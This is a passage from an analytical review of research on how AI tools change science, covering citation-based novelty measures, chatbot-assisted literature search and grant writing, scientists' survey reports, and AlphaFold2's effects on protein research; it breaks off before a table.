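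### Unusual papers with the same sources

Individual papers can each combine unusual sources while the papers as a group draw heavily on the same one. Suppose ten scientists in ten fields each write a paper with 20 references, all to their own field. The references divide evenly over ten fields, so their entropy is 2.30. Each scientist then adopts an image-recognition method and replaces ten of the references with papers on computer vision. Every paper now combines two literatures that its field rarely combines, so all ten can score as novel. But half of all the references now go to computer vision and 5% to each of the original ten fields, so the entropy falls to 1.84, equivalent to an even spread over about six fields.

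Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real citations. AI papers cited 53% more work from other fields, but those citations were as concentrated as if they had gone evenly to 2.7 fields, compared with 3.9 for other papers. The team estimated how each citation habit contributed to the novelty of the median AI paper:

| Source of the difference | Effect on the novelty score |
|---|---|
| More citations to other fields | +2.5 |
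| Concentration of those citations in fewer fields | −1.8 |
| More citations within the paper's own field | −5.2 |
| Everything else | +17.2 |
| Total | +12.7 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the large remainder to the use of AI to search for ideas. But a remainder can come from anything the model leaves out, so it doesn't identify a cause.

The way they counted citations also explains part of the concentration. For AI papers, they included only citations to other AI papers, and computer science is the main source of those. Castro-Torres and colleagues counted citations to all works and found no general loss of interest in other fields. AI papers therefore seem to have concentrated sources because they share computer science as an additional source, not because their authors have stopped drawing on other fields.

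In the example, the ten scientists still study ten subjects. The range of subjects would narrow only if something else also happened, such as AI users gathering around the same datasets, and novelty scores are poorly suited to detecting that. If a hundred papers apply the same network to the same collection of tumour images, each can score as novel because it cites both oncology and computer vision, even though the papers are nearly the same.

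What scientists cite can also change differently from what they write about. Nee and colleagues drew 47,959 articles at random from six fields between 2010 and 2025. They measured the spread of topics within each article, not across articles. Two topics are 1/3 apart if they share a subfield, 2/3 apart if they share only a field, and 1 apart if they belong to different fields. With p for each topic's share of the article and d for the distance between two topics,

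spread = Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ, summed over all ordered pairs of topics.

An article with three equal topics, two in one subfield and one in another field, scores 0.52. Between 2010 and 2022, the average score fell by 0.0144, while the works that articles cited stayed about as varied or became slightly more so. The fall is small, but it supports the main point that scientists can draw on sources as varied as ever while writing more focused papers.

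The studies disagree mostly because they measured different things. Ding and colleagues and Chen and colleagues measured which sources each paper combines, while Hao and colleagues and Castro-Torres and colleagues measured how widely the papers spread across subjects, so both results can be correct.

### Borrowed references and coined names

The high novelty scores may still exaggerate how original the papers are. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the recombinant result may be "partly (perhaps even largely) mechanical". A biologist who uses computer vision to outline cells has to cite both biology and computer science, so the paper gets a high score even if its biological question is routine. Bringing a method into a new field can be an advance, but a score based on the reference list can't distinguish an advance from a routine application.

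The differences between roles fit this explanation. Tool papers have the largest advantage in recombinant novelty and the smallest in new phrases, as one would expect if their authors borrowed a method without changing the field's ideas. But borrowing may not explain everything, because foundational papers have no outside problem to connect to AI and still have an advantage of 10.3 points. The ranking of the roles is also less certain than the overall result. When Ding and colleagues left out computer science and combined recombinant novelty with citations, AI papers kept their advantage, but tool papers no longer ranked above adaptation papers.

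A direct test would be to delete every reference to computer science and recalculate the scores. If the advantage vanished, it came from the borrowed references. Ding and colleagues' robustness checks don't include this test, so we don't know how much of the 16.1 points reflects new thinking. If the advantage comes from rare pairings, it should also fade with time, because biology and computer vision stop being a rare pair once thousands of papers cite both. We can't tell whether that has happened from an average over 2004 to 2024.

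Measures based on new words avoid the problem of borrowed references, but they also count the names of new software. People who build software usually name it, and the name counts as a new word as soon as another paper mentions it. Bianchini and colleagues give examples including DeepDTA, which predicts how strongly drugs bind to their targets, and ClassyFire, which classifies chemical compounds. Such names may be why adaptation papers, whose authors build modified models, introduce the most new phrases. Some of the new phrases, such as "protein concavity", describe something in nature. The text measures are therefore better evidence of new ideas than the reference measures, but they show a much smaller difference.

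### Change over time

Two teams followed whole fields over time instead of comparing AI papers with others. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 7,180,635 computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They studied AI as a subject of research and did not measure whether anyone used it as an assistant.

For each year, they picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in every abstract, counted how many papers shared each keyword, and computed the Gini coefficient of the counts. The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and rose to 0.33 by 2025. The Gini coefficient for citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, and AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to over 55%.

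Researchers moved towards AI as well. Lu and colleagues classified each author each year under AI, systems or theory, based on most of their papers that year, and recorded 918,862 moves between these subjects, 53.8% of them into AI. AI's net gain could be as low as about 70,000 if all the other moves, which ended in systems or theory, started in AI. An author who alternates between two subjects is also counted at every move, so the number of moves into AI overstates how many researchers left other subjects for good.

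The team counted a noun as an idea once at least ten papers used it in two consecutive years, and counted the idea as dead after three years below that level. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the deep-learning boom, and again after the Transformer, but declined after each jump. The number of ideas in use grew towards a ceiling and later fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer.

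Lu and colleagues argue that a breakthrough attracts so many researchers that it uses up the variety the next one would come from. They found this cycle in structural biology after both AlphaFold and cryo-electron microscopy, an imaging technique that is not a form of AI. If they are right, some of the crowding around AI would happen around any very successful method.

The rise in keyword concentration is convincing, partly because the measure had been flat for so long while the field grew. The evidence of exhaustion is weaker, because a field can use fewer nouns after settling on one name for an idea, even if it has just as many ideas. The data also come from a December 2025 snapshot that probably misses some late papers, which would make the latest ideas look scarcer than they are. Lu and colleagues say that the period since large language models appeared is too short for a definitive claim.

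The cycle may be another reason why studies disagree. New terms multiply soon after a breakthrough, then become scarcer some years later while more people work on the same things. A study that pools twenty years of papers could find more new terms on average even if the field had already begun to narrow.

Nee and colleagues looked for a change after 2022, when chatbots became widely available. They compared 83 subfields to test whether those with more AI papers in 2010–2018 changed differently from the others. They also reconstructed the publication histories of 1,754 authors to see whether specialists were becoming generalists. The table shows the estimated difference for each one-standard-deviation increase in earlier AI intensity.

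| Outcome | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of topics within a paper | 0.0000 | −0.0047 to 0.0047 |
| Variety of the works a paper cites | 0.0047 | −0.0127 to 0.0220 |
| Team size (logarithm) | 0.0127 | −0.0166 to 0.0419 |
| Variety of an author's earlier topics | 0.0235 | −0.0005 to 0.0476 |
| Author's experience in the paper's subfield (logarithm) | −0.0467 | −0.1719 to 0.0785 |

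Every interval includes zero, but some are more informative than others. The first is narrow enough to exclude a difference larger than about a third of the decline between 2010 and 2022. The fourth is compatible with a noticeable broadening of authors' interests, and the last with almost any difference.

Even the precise estimate of zero has a limited meaning. A subfield's closeness to AI research before 2019 poorly predicts who uses chatbots now, since historians can consult one as easily as roboticists can. The comparison between subfields would also give zero if chatbots had changed them all equally. And a measure of the spread of topics within single papers can't detect whether many papers have converged on the same topics.

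### Disagreements that remain

Chen and colleagues found AI papers more disruptive at the median, while Hao and colleagues found them less disruptive on average. The distinction between sources and subjects doesn't settle this disagreement. The two teams used different databases, definitions of AI and summaries of the disruption scores, and any of these differences could reverse the direction of the result. The CD index is so unreliable that neither result deserves much weight until someone runs both comparisons on the same papers.

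Another result from Bianchini and colleagues is hard to square with crowding. They measured the distance from each paper to the most similar paper of the previous five years. If AI users were mostly repeating each other, AI papers should be closer to their nearest predecessors than other papers are, but they were slightly further away, by 0.005 on a scale where 0 means identical. The difference is tiny, and a group of papers can cover a smaller area without each paper being closer to its nearest neighbour, but the result is still mild evidence against outright duplication.

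The teams also disagree about what counts as an AI paper:

| Study | Papers | What counts as AI | Share counted as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | 227.9 million, 1960–2024 | A language model finds an AI method in the abstract | 2.8% to 10.7% of works with a stated method in 2024, by domain |
| Ding and colleagues | 1.1 million, 2004–2024 | Keywords, then a language-model filter | 62%, because of the sampling |
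| Chen and colleagues | 93.9 million, 2000–2021 | Any of 25 terms in the abstract | 3% |
| Bianchini and colleagues | About 3 million, 2000–2022 | An AI or machine-learning tag in OpenAlex | About 35%, in selected fields |

A term search counts papers that only mention deep learning, and an automatic tag may too. These papers could raise or lower the novelty scores for reasons unrelated to using AI. No one has applied all four definitions to the same set of papers, which would be the simplest way to find out how much the choice of definition matters.

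All four studies depend mainly on what authors put in titles and abstracts, and many authors who use AI don't mention it there. Castro-Torres and colleagues checked the full text of 347,522 *PLOS ONE* articles. Their model found AI methods in 7.6% of the full texts but only 2.1% of the abstracts. They didn't check the full-text labels for false positives, so the true gap may be smaller. Authors who mention AI in the abstract are probably those whose main interest is the AI, and their papers may resemble each other more than papers that use AI for one routine step. If so, the four studies overstate how much AI users in general crowd together. Like Hao and colleagues' study, they also miss nearly everyone who uses a chatbot only to find ideas or draft text.

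## Language models in literature search, writing and grant proposals

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate when they were exploring possible research directions, but when they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked for criticism or refinement.

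The evidence on these uses is mixed. Chatbots seem to lead scientists to somewhat less familiar papers, but grant proposals with more AI-like text are more similar to what agencies already fund.

### Searching with a chatbot

A search engine points to pages by many authors, while a chatbot usually gives one answer. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Copenhagen, compared the variety of claims in search results and language model answers. The researchers gave 27 language models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics. They used another model to split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, then grouped claims that meant the same thing. For comparison, they used the top 40 Google results on each topic.

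They measured variety as exp(H), where H is the entropy of the groups. This gives the number of equally common claims that would have the same entropy. For example, ten equally common claims have an entropy of 2.30, and exp(2.30) ≈ 10.

Google's results scored 3,110 on average and GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621, so search was 18.7% more varied. (The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than Google, but the correct figure is 15.7%.) Most models scored much lower, with an estimated average of about 940 for those that relied on their training alone and about 1,600 for those that could also draw on passages from web pages. Newer models generally gave more varied answers than older ones, but larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

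This result applies only partly to scientific literature. The topics included nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Falklands War, which people write about very differently from research questions. The claims also didn't have to be true, so every distinct error on a web page counted as variety. The finding is most relevant to scientists who ask a chatbot to summarise an unfamiliar field and then read no further. A thousand such scientists might together learn of fewer competing claims than a thousand people who each read different pages.

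*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) compares experts' literature searches for eight projects with those of three AI systems from mid-2025. The systems returned 701 references, including relevant papers that the experts had missed, but 31% of Gemini's references were irrelevant. The comparison doesn't show whether many scientists using the same system would get the same papers.

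The best evidence on what scientists read comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The study used 246 million views and downloads from arXiv, an online archive of preprints in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, and the study compared how reading changed after that date among visitors from Bing and visitors from Google. Relative to Google's visitors, Bing's opened books at a 26.3% higher rate, and the papers they opened were 0.18 years newer and had fewer citations.

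Kusumegi and colleagues found a similar change in citations. They dated each author's adoption of language models from the first preprint whose abstract looked AI-assisted, then compared adopters with similar authors who hadn't adopted. Adopters became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were 0.38 years younger and had about 2% fewer citations. The researchers conclude that language models direct scientists to a broader body of knowledge, contrary to the fear that they would reinforce the dominance of the most famous papers.

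That conclusion is reasonable for individual readers, but the measures leave room for doubt. Younger papers have had less time to collect citations, so "younger" and "less cited" may be partly the same finding. Newer references can also accompany narrowing. Evans found that as journals went online, authors cited more recent work but concentrated their citations on fewer articles, so he counted the shift to recent work as part of a narrowing. Kusumegi and colleagues measured how well known the cited works were, but not whether different adopters were converging on the same ones, so a chatbot that recommended the same obscure book to everyone would score well on their measures.

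Their results don't contradict those of Wright and colleagues. A chatbot can introduce each scientist to something unfamiliar even if its answers contain less variety than the web as a whole.

### More papers, and different citations

After adoption, researchers' output also rose, by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on the biology archive bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, an archive for social science, law and the humanities. Depending on the archive, the gains were 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, the largest of any group, and 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. If language models help more people publish in English, they could widen science by bringing in researchers with different interests, but Kusumegi and colleagues didn't measure which subjects the extra papers covered.

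The increase may be partly an artefact, because a scientist counts as an adopter only after posting a paper that looks AI-assisted, and is more likely to post one during a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their data also end in June 2024, before much more capable models were released.

Yan and Ni looked at what happened to citations around AI-assisted papers. They estimated the share of AI-like text in about two million articles from PubMed Central, a mainly biomedical archive, and compared each author's work in a field across years. Stable differences between authors therefore can't explain their results. The table shows how three citation measures differed between a paper with no AI-like text and one made up entirely of it, using citations from the first 18 months:

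| Year of publication | Disruption (CD index) | Range of fields cited (entropy) | Concentration of fields cited (Herfindahl index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −0.165 | 1.277 | −0.561 |
| 2022 | −0.002 | 1.225 | −0.539 |
| 2023 | 0.274 | 0.739 | −0.328 |
| 2024 | 0.335 | 0.455 | −0.207 |

Real papers differ much less than this. In 2024, papers with ten percentage points more AI-like text scored about 0.03 higher on the CD index, which measures disruption. This association had turned from negative to positive, and in a separate breakdown it was positive in all 26 fields. Papers with more AI-like text still drew on a wider range of fields in 2024, but the difference had shrunk by nearly two-thirds. Yan and Ni suggest that AI may help authors recombine sources close to their own subject without leading them into other fields.

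A simpler explanation for the smaller lead is that ordinary papers polished with ChatGPT joined the group with AI-like text. ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, so it can't explain that year's strong association. The measure must have been detecting a style of writing, perhaps one that suits broad overviews. Suppose that in 2021 the only papers with much AI-like text were 100 broad overviews with an entropy of 1.5, while other papers averaged 1.0, a gap of 0.5. By 2024, researchers have used ChatGPT to polish another 150 ordinary papers with an entropy of 1.0. The average for papers with AI-like text is now (100 × 1.5 + 150 × 1.0) / 250 = 1.2, and the gap has fallen to 0.2, even though nobody has changed what they read.

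This kind of dilution could bring the association with disruption closer to zero, but it couldn't turn a negative association into a positive one. A change in citing habits could, because the CD index rises when later papers cite a work without citing its references, so it depends partly on which references the author chose. Suppose ten later papers cite a study, and five of them also cite one of its references. The simplified index is (5 − 5) / 10 = 0. Now suppose a chatbot had led the author to replace a famous review with a recent, little-known paper that makes the same point. If three of those five papers shared only the famous review with the study, they would now count toward disruption, and the index would rise to (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6 even though the study's finding was the same.

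Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters do cite younger and less-cited works, which makes this explanation plausible. Yan and Ni checked that their result held with the full CD index, with controls for team size and with different citation windows, but they don't list a check for the number, age or fame of a paper's references. They also say that the index doesn't directly measure creativity or scientific value. Until someone adjusts for those features of the references, the rise in the CD index is weak evidence that AI-assisted papers contain bolder ideas.

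AI-assisted writing may also change which papers reviewers trust. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal or at a conference for preprints without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance for AI-assisted ones. They warn that editors who can no longer use the writing to help judge a paper may rely more on the author's reputation or institution. That would hurt newcomers, including the non-native English speakers whom the technology otherwise helps.

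### Grant proposals

A grant proposal describes research before it happens, so it shows more directly which directions scientists choose. But unsuccessful proposals are normally confidential. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) searched 221,425 funded abstracts from US and UK agencies for AI-like wording, but funded abstracts alone can't show whether AI helps a proposal win funding.

For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained successful and unsuccessful proposals from two large US research universities, about 4,100 to the NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most basic science outside biomedicine. They also analysed the public abstracts of about 74,000 NIH and 57,000 NSF awards. All the proposals and awards dated from 2021 to 2025, and the main comparisons used those from 2023 onwards.

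To estimate AI use, the team asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite abstracts from 2021, then compared how often each word appeared in the original and rewritten sentences. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of original sentences and 9% of rewritten ones. If it appears in 3% of the sentences in a new set of abstracts, that suggests AI modified (3 − 1) / (9 − 1) = 25% of those sentences. The real method combines evidence from many words. Most abstracts from 2023 onwards fell into two groups, one with almost no AI-modified sentences and the other with around 10–15%.

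For distinctiveness, the team embedded each abstract and measured its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. They ranked the abstracts by this distance, so a lower rank means that a project is closer to recently funded work. They then compared proposals and awards by the same investigator. The table shows the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles of AI use:

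| Outcome | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of awards | about 4 percentile points lower | about 5 percentile points lower |
| Chance that a proposal wins funding | about 4 percentage points higher | no significant difference |
| Publications in the first one to two years | about 5% more | no significant difference |
| Publications in the top 5% by citations | no significant difference | no significant difference |

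Greater AI use is associated with lower distinctiveness at both agencies, including among submitted proposals. The NSF sample is too small to establish whether the association between AI use and funding success differs between the agencies. A rise in AI use of one standard deviation is associated with an estimated increase in the chance of funding of 3.2 percentage points at NIH and 0.5 points at NSF. The standard error for NSF implies a 95% interval of about −3.4 to 4.3 points, which includes the NIH estimate.

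The NIH result also depends on comparing proposals from the same investigator. When Qian and colleagues adjusted only for year, field and the amount requested, the association was about a third as large and not statistically significant. Comparing proposals from the same investigator removes the effect of stable differences in talent and reputation, but not of other differences between the proposals. For example, an investigator might use a chatbot to revise a rejected proposal, which could then do better because it answered the reviewers' criticisms.

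Similarly, Qian and colleagues point out that proposals written with more AI may be less distinctive because investigators rely on it most for proposals that were already incremental. They also didn't test whether the less distinctive proposals were the ones that succeeded. Their results therefore don't show that AI helped proposals win by making them safer.

To check whether AI was changing the ideas or only making the abstracts sound alike, the team measured the distinctiveness of 2021 abstracts before and after GPT-3.5 rewrote them. The averages were almost identical, which is good evidence that polishing alone doesn't explain the result. The result depends more on the choice of detector. When the team repeated the analysis with rewrites by Gemini instead of GPT-3.5, the link with distinctiveness was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that GPT-3.5 better matches the chatbots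 applicants were using in 2023, which is plausible.

On average, proposals with more AI-like text were no further from the investigator's own proposals of the previous two years than proposals with less. If AI were making distant subjects much easier to enter, its heaviest users would probably move further from their past work, at least sometimes. They may, however, have used AI to explore distant ideas that never became proposals.

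The most likely interpretation is that language models help scientists present projects in forms that agencies recognise, and that this is associated with a small shift towards familiar work. A drop of five percentile points would move a proposal from the middle of the ranking to the 45th percentile. This is hardly noticeable in one application, but it could matter across a whole agency if most applicants' proposals shifted in the same way.

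### Where the saved time goes

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026) reports a survey of 637 active scientists in the US and UK and an analysis of 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini. Google and Google DeepMind carried out the study with MIT FutureTech, a research group. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), scientists who reported a net time saving gained an average of just under seven hours a week and put most of that time back into research.

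Some of the time saved goes to checking the AI's work. Codreanu told Scientific American that 89% of respondents who save time spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Hall notes in the same article, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that the team recruited respondents through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

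About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. A backlog grows faster when AI speeds up thinking more than testing. Suppose a laboratory has 12 ideas worth testing each year but can test only 10, so its backlog grows by 2 a year. If AI raises those numbers to 18 and 11, the backlog grows by 7 a year, even though the laboratory is testing more ideas than before.

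A larger backlog of hypotheses doesn't necessarily contain more good ones. In an interview in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu said the team hadn't examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. Chatbots also make it easy to write down ideas that scientists would previously have dismissed immediately.

The answers about research directions seem to conflict. Most respondents said that AI was broadening research agendas and raising ambitions in their fields, but about half said that it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Codreanu explained to Gamble that AI can inspire broader plans by bringing together literature from several disciplines, but other pressures also affect which project a scientist chooses. Scientists know their own projects better than they know the rest of their field, so the answers about safer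 projects probably deserve more weight. These answers are still opinions, and the survey couldn't show what the same scientists would have chosen without AI.

### Choosing what to test

When a laboratory has more ideas than it can test, the way it ranks them determines which directions it explores.

Suppose a laboratory can run eight tests a year and has four safe ideas and four bold ones. A safe idea has a 60% chance of success and is worth 1 if it succeeds, so its expected value is 0.6. A bold idea has a 10% chance and is worth 5, so its expected value is 0.5. The laboratory tests all eight, so half its tests are of bold ideas. AI then supplies ten more ideas of each kind, with the same chances and values. If the laboratory ranks ideas by expected value and can still run only eight tests, it will test only safe ideas. The share of tests given to bold ideas falls from half to zero, even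 though the laboratory has more bold ideas than before.

The same shortage can favour bold work. If a successful bold idea is worth 8, its expected value is 0.8, and all eight tests go to bold ideas. When tests are scarce, a small difference in how a laboratory values success can greatly change which ideas it tests. A junior researcher who needs steady publications may count every published paper as worth about 1, which makes safe ideas far more attractive. A funder that rewards major discoveries could make bold ideas more attractive.

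A longer list of ideas is also more likely to include an excellent bold one, but this helps a laboratory only if it can recognise that idea. Suppose every safe idea has an expected value of 0.6, while a bold idea's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A laboratory with one bold idea expects 0.5 from it before judging it, and will usually prefer a safe one. If it has five bold ideas and can judge them accurately before testing, it can expect 5/6, or about 0.83, from the best. If it can't tell them apart, it can expect only 0.5 from a random pick.

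The effect of the bottleneck therefore depends heavily on how well people or AI can judge untested ideas. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value, but says the hard part is deciding how to weigh these criteria. Scores based on past results may be least reliable for the boldest ideas, because those have the fewest precedents. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

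More testing capacity would ease the choice, but it will grow faster in some fields than in others. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to confirm a prediction about a protein's function, a biologist has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive, and James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they mostly handle some kinds of chemistry experiment and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that the clearest AI breakthroughs are concentrated in fields with good existing data. Scientists may therefore turn to questions that a computer or a robot can answer quickly, and leave equally promising questions about whole animals or slow-developing diseases in the backlog.

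## AlphaFold2 as a natural experiment

In 2021, working out a protein's shape became almost free, though laboratory work on proteins remains slow. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but working out the shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. By 2021, they had done this for fewer than 0.1% of known proteins.

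AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. It compares the protein's amino acid chain with related chains from other species. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably lie close to each other in the folded protein. AlphaFold2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Where the score is above 70, the predicted path of the chain is usually reliable.

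### Why the release works as a test

Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found a strong association between AlphaFold2 use and novel protein structures. As in other comparisons of adopters, this may partly reflect which laboratories chose to use the tool. Zhengyi Yu, for example, found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it.

A natural experiment avoids some of this by using an event that scientists didn't choose. AlphaFold2 came as a surprise. Until 2016, winning teams in a regular blind contest for predicting protein structures rarely averaged above 40 points out of 100. DeepMind's first version of AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, about as accurate as laboratory methods. In July 2021, DeepMind released the code and 365,000 predicted structures, and a year later it expanded the free database to more than 200 million.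 In Kellogg Insight's *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight*, the economist Ryan Hill says that "one day, Google DeepMind just ran their algorithm on every known protein".

AlphaFold2 became available to everyone at once, so no group of structural biologists went without it. To measure its effect, researchers have to compare the field before and after the release, or compare proteins for which the predictions added a lot with those for which they added little.

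### A long decline stops

Sun and colleagues first looked at the field's past, using 245,396 experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where structural biologists deposit their results. They grouped proteins whose sequences were at least 70% identical, and counted a structure as novel if nobody had deposited one from the same group more than a year earlier. Structures that one team deposited on the same day counted as a single project.

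Before the release, the novel share fell by 1.2 percentage points a year. Afterwards it was flat, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than it would have been had the earlier decline continued.

Nearly all of those 4.4 points come from extending the earlier trend. The trend line falls by 1.2 points a year, or about 4 points between July 2021 and late 2024, while the actual share hardly moved. The estimate therefore depends on the old decline continuing at the same speed, but a share heading towards zero has to level off eventually. The decline largely stopped at the right time, which is evidence that AlphaFold2 mattered, but weaker evidence than a rise would have been.

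Sun and colleagues looked for signs that AlphaFold2 caused the bend. The bend appeared among proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts with a confidence of at least 70 and was largely absent among the rest. A general revival of interest in unfamiliar proteins would probably have affected both groups, so this difference is their best evidence from the archive.

They also found that papers citing AlphaFold2 covered 38.3% more novel sequences than other papers from the same period, and that the other papers showed no detectable bend. This evidence is less convincing, because scientists who were already working on a novel protein had more reason to use AlphaFold2. Suppose 20 of 100 papers study novel proteins, and half of those cite AlphaFold2, while a tenth of the other 80 do. Then 56% of the citing papers study novel proteins (10 of 18), compared with 12% of the rest (10 of 82), even if AlphaFold2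 changed nobody's choice of protein.

The effect sizes are also hard to reconcile. Papers citing AlphaFold2 accounted for 20.5% of new structures in 2024. If they were 38.3% more novel than the rest, they raised the overall novel share only about 8% above the share among the rest. For that to add 4.4 points, 56% of the work that didn't cite AlphaFold2 would have to be novel, which seems far too high. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reports, by a different count, that only 11.5% of recent deposits were the first structure of a protein. Either many laboratories used AlphaFold2 without citing it, or the earlier decline would have slowed anyway.

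### Harder proteins, worse-looking results

Structures from papers that cite AlphaFold2 have a higher R-free, a standard measure of how poorly the finished model fits the X-ray data. They were also built from lower-resolution, or less detailed, data. Resolution depends mainly on the crystal and the imaging, which a prediction can't improve. When Sun and colleagues compared structures with the same resolution, the difference in R-free vanished.

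Suppose, for illustration, that R-free averages 0.20 with sharp data and 0.28 with blurry data, whether or not a team uses AlphaFold2. If 70% of AlphaFold2 structures but only 30% of the others come from blurry data, the AlphaFold2 structures average 0.256 and the others 0.224. AlphaFold2 structures then look worse overall, although they are equally good at each level of data quality. The pattern suggests that scientists used AlphaFold2 on difficult proteins. Anyone who judged the tool by average quality would miss this.

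### Biologists who use structures

Sun and colleagues used a language model to search 2.89 million papers that mention genes for those that use protein structures without solving any, and found 248,191. The share of these papers that studied genes whose proteins had no experimental structure had been falling. It began to rise after 2021, and by 2025 it was 5.58 percentage points above the earlier trend.

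To check that this wasn't part of a wider change in biology, they used a difference-in-differences design. The comparison group was papers that mention genes but don't use structures:

effect = change in papers that use structures − change in papers that don't.

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as laboratories reopening after the pandemic. The two groups had moved in parallel until 2020. By 2025, the estimated effect was 5.22 points.

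Sun and colleagues also estimate that AlphaFold2 raised the share of structure-using papers on possibly understudied human genes by 3.24 percentage points, or 29% of the 2020 level. An earlier model had flagged 6,981 of 15,056 human genes as possibly understudied, given their chemical, physical and biological features. The increase is again relative to a falling trend, and the share itself levelled out.

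Some of the downstream effect could come from papers changing groups. A biologist who has always studied an unsolved protein can now add a predicted structure to a paper, which moves the paper into the group that uses structures. Suppose 25 of 100 structure-using papers concern unsolved genes, and ten more papers on such genes join the group because their authors consulted AlphaFold2. The share rises from 25% to 32% (35/110), although everyone studies the same genes as before. This is a serious alternative explanation because the group grew much faster after 2021, mostly through papers citing AlphaFold2.

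### Following proteins instead of papers

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) avoids that problem by counting all papers about each protein, whether or not they use its structure. It tracks 546,646 proteins in Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts link proteins to important papers. About 8% of these proteins already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold2 added little to what biologists knew about their shapes, but it added a great deal for the other 92%.

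Among papers that don't report structures, research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to research on the solved ones, depending on how papers on several proteins are counted. By 2024 the relative increase was 35–40%. Hill and Stein's averages imply that unsolved proteins received about 44% of the research before the release. A relative increase of 22% would raise that share to about 49%.

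One of their examples shows how a prediction can start a new line of work. Andrea Pauli's team knew that a protein called Bouncer on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold2 predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. This led the team to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, and they tested the idea in the laboratory.

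Research on unsolved proteins rose only relative to research on solved ones. In one of Hill and Stein's regressions, annual papers per protein fell by 39% for solved proteins and 29% for unsolved ones, a relative rise of 16% for the unsolved group. Both numbers probably fell because experts need time to add recent papers to the database. If the experts were slower to add papers on well-studied proteins, or judged more of them redundant, the data would show a shift even if research had not changed. But the two groups followed similar trends before 2021, which makes a sudden change in how experts added papers less likely.

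Citations only partly support the claim that AlphaFold2 caused the relative rise in papers on unsolved proteins. In 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold2 about 50% more often than papers on solved ones, but only about 2% of all the protein papers cited it. If the whole relative rise by 2024 came from extra work on unsolved proteins, that work would make up more than a quarter of the papers on them. Since so few papers cited AlphaFold2, most of the extra work must have used it without citing it, built on others' use of it, or had another cause.

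Drug research shows no clear shift. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein, an early step in finding a drug, and estimated a relative rise of 2% for unsolved proteins. The 95% interval runs from about −22% to +34%, so the data don't rule out a rise as large as the one in basic research. Drug companies also keep many of their tests private. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists have to establish what a protein does and how it relates to disease before anyone tries to target it.

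### More work on proteins already solved

AlphaFold2 did not replace experiments. Hill and Stein found that structural biologists deposited about as many structures after its release as before. Many used the predictions to finish their own work. In molecular replacement, for example, X-ray teams can now use a predicted structure as the template. Before the release, they were about 40 percentage points less likely to use the technique on proteins without a known relative than on other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was under 10 points, because AlphaFold2 had made the technique useful for unfamiliar proteins too.

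Mohnen and Gans nevertheless conclude that AlphaFold2 drew experiments towards familiar proteins. They followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025 and measured each one's coverage, the share of its amino acids that AlphaFold2 predicts with a confidence of at least 70. They then tested whether deposits changed more after the release for proteins with higher coverage. The table shows the estimated effect of coverage on several kinds of deposit:

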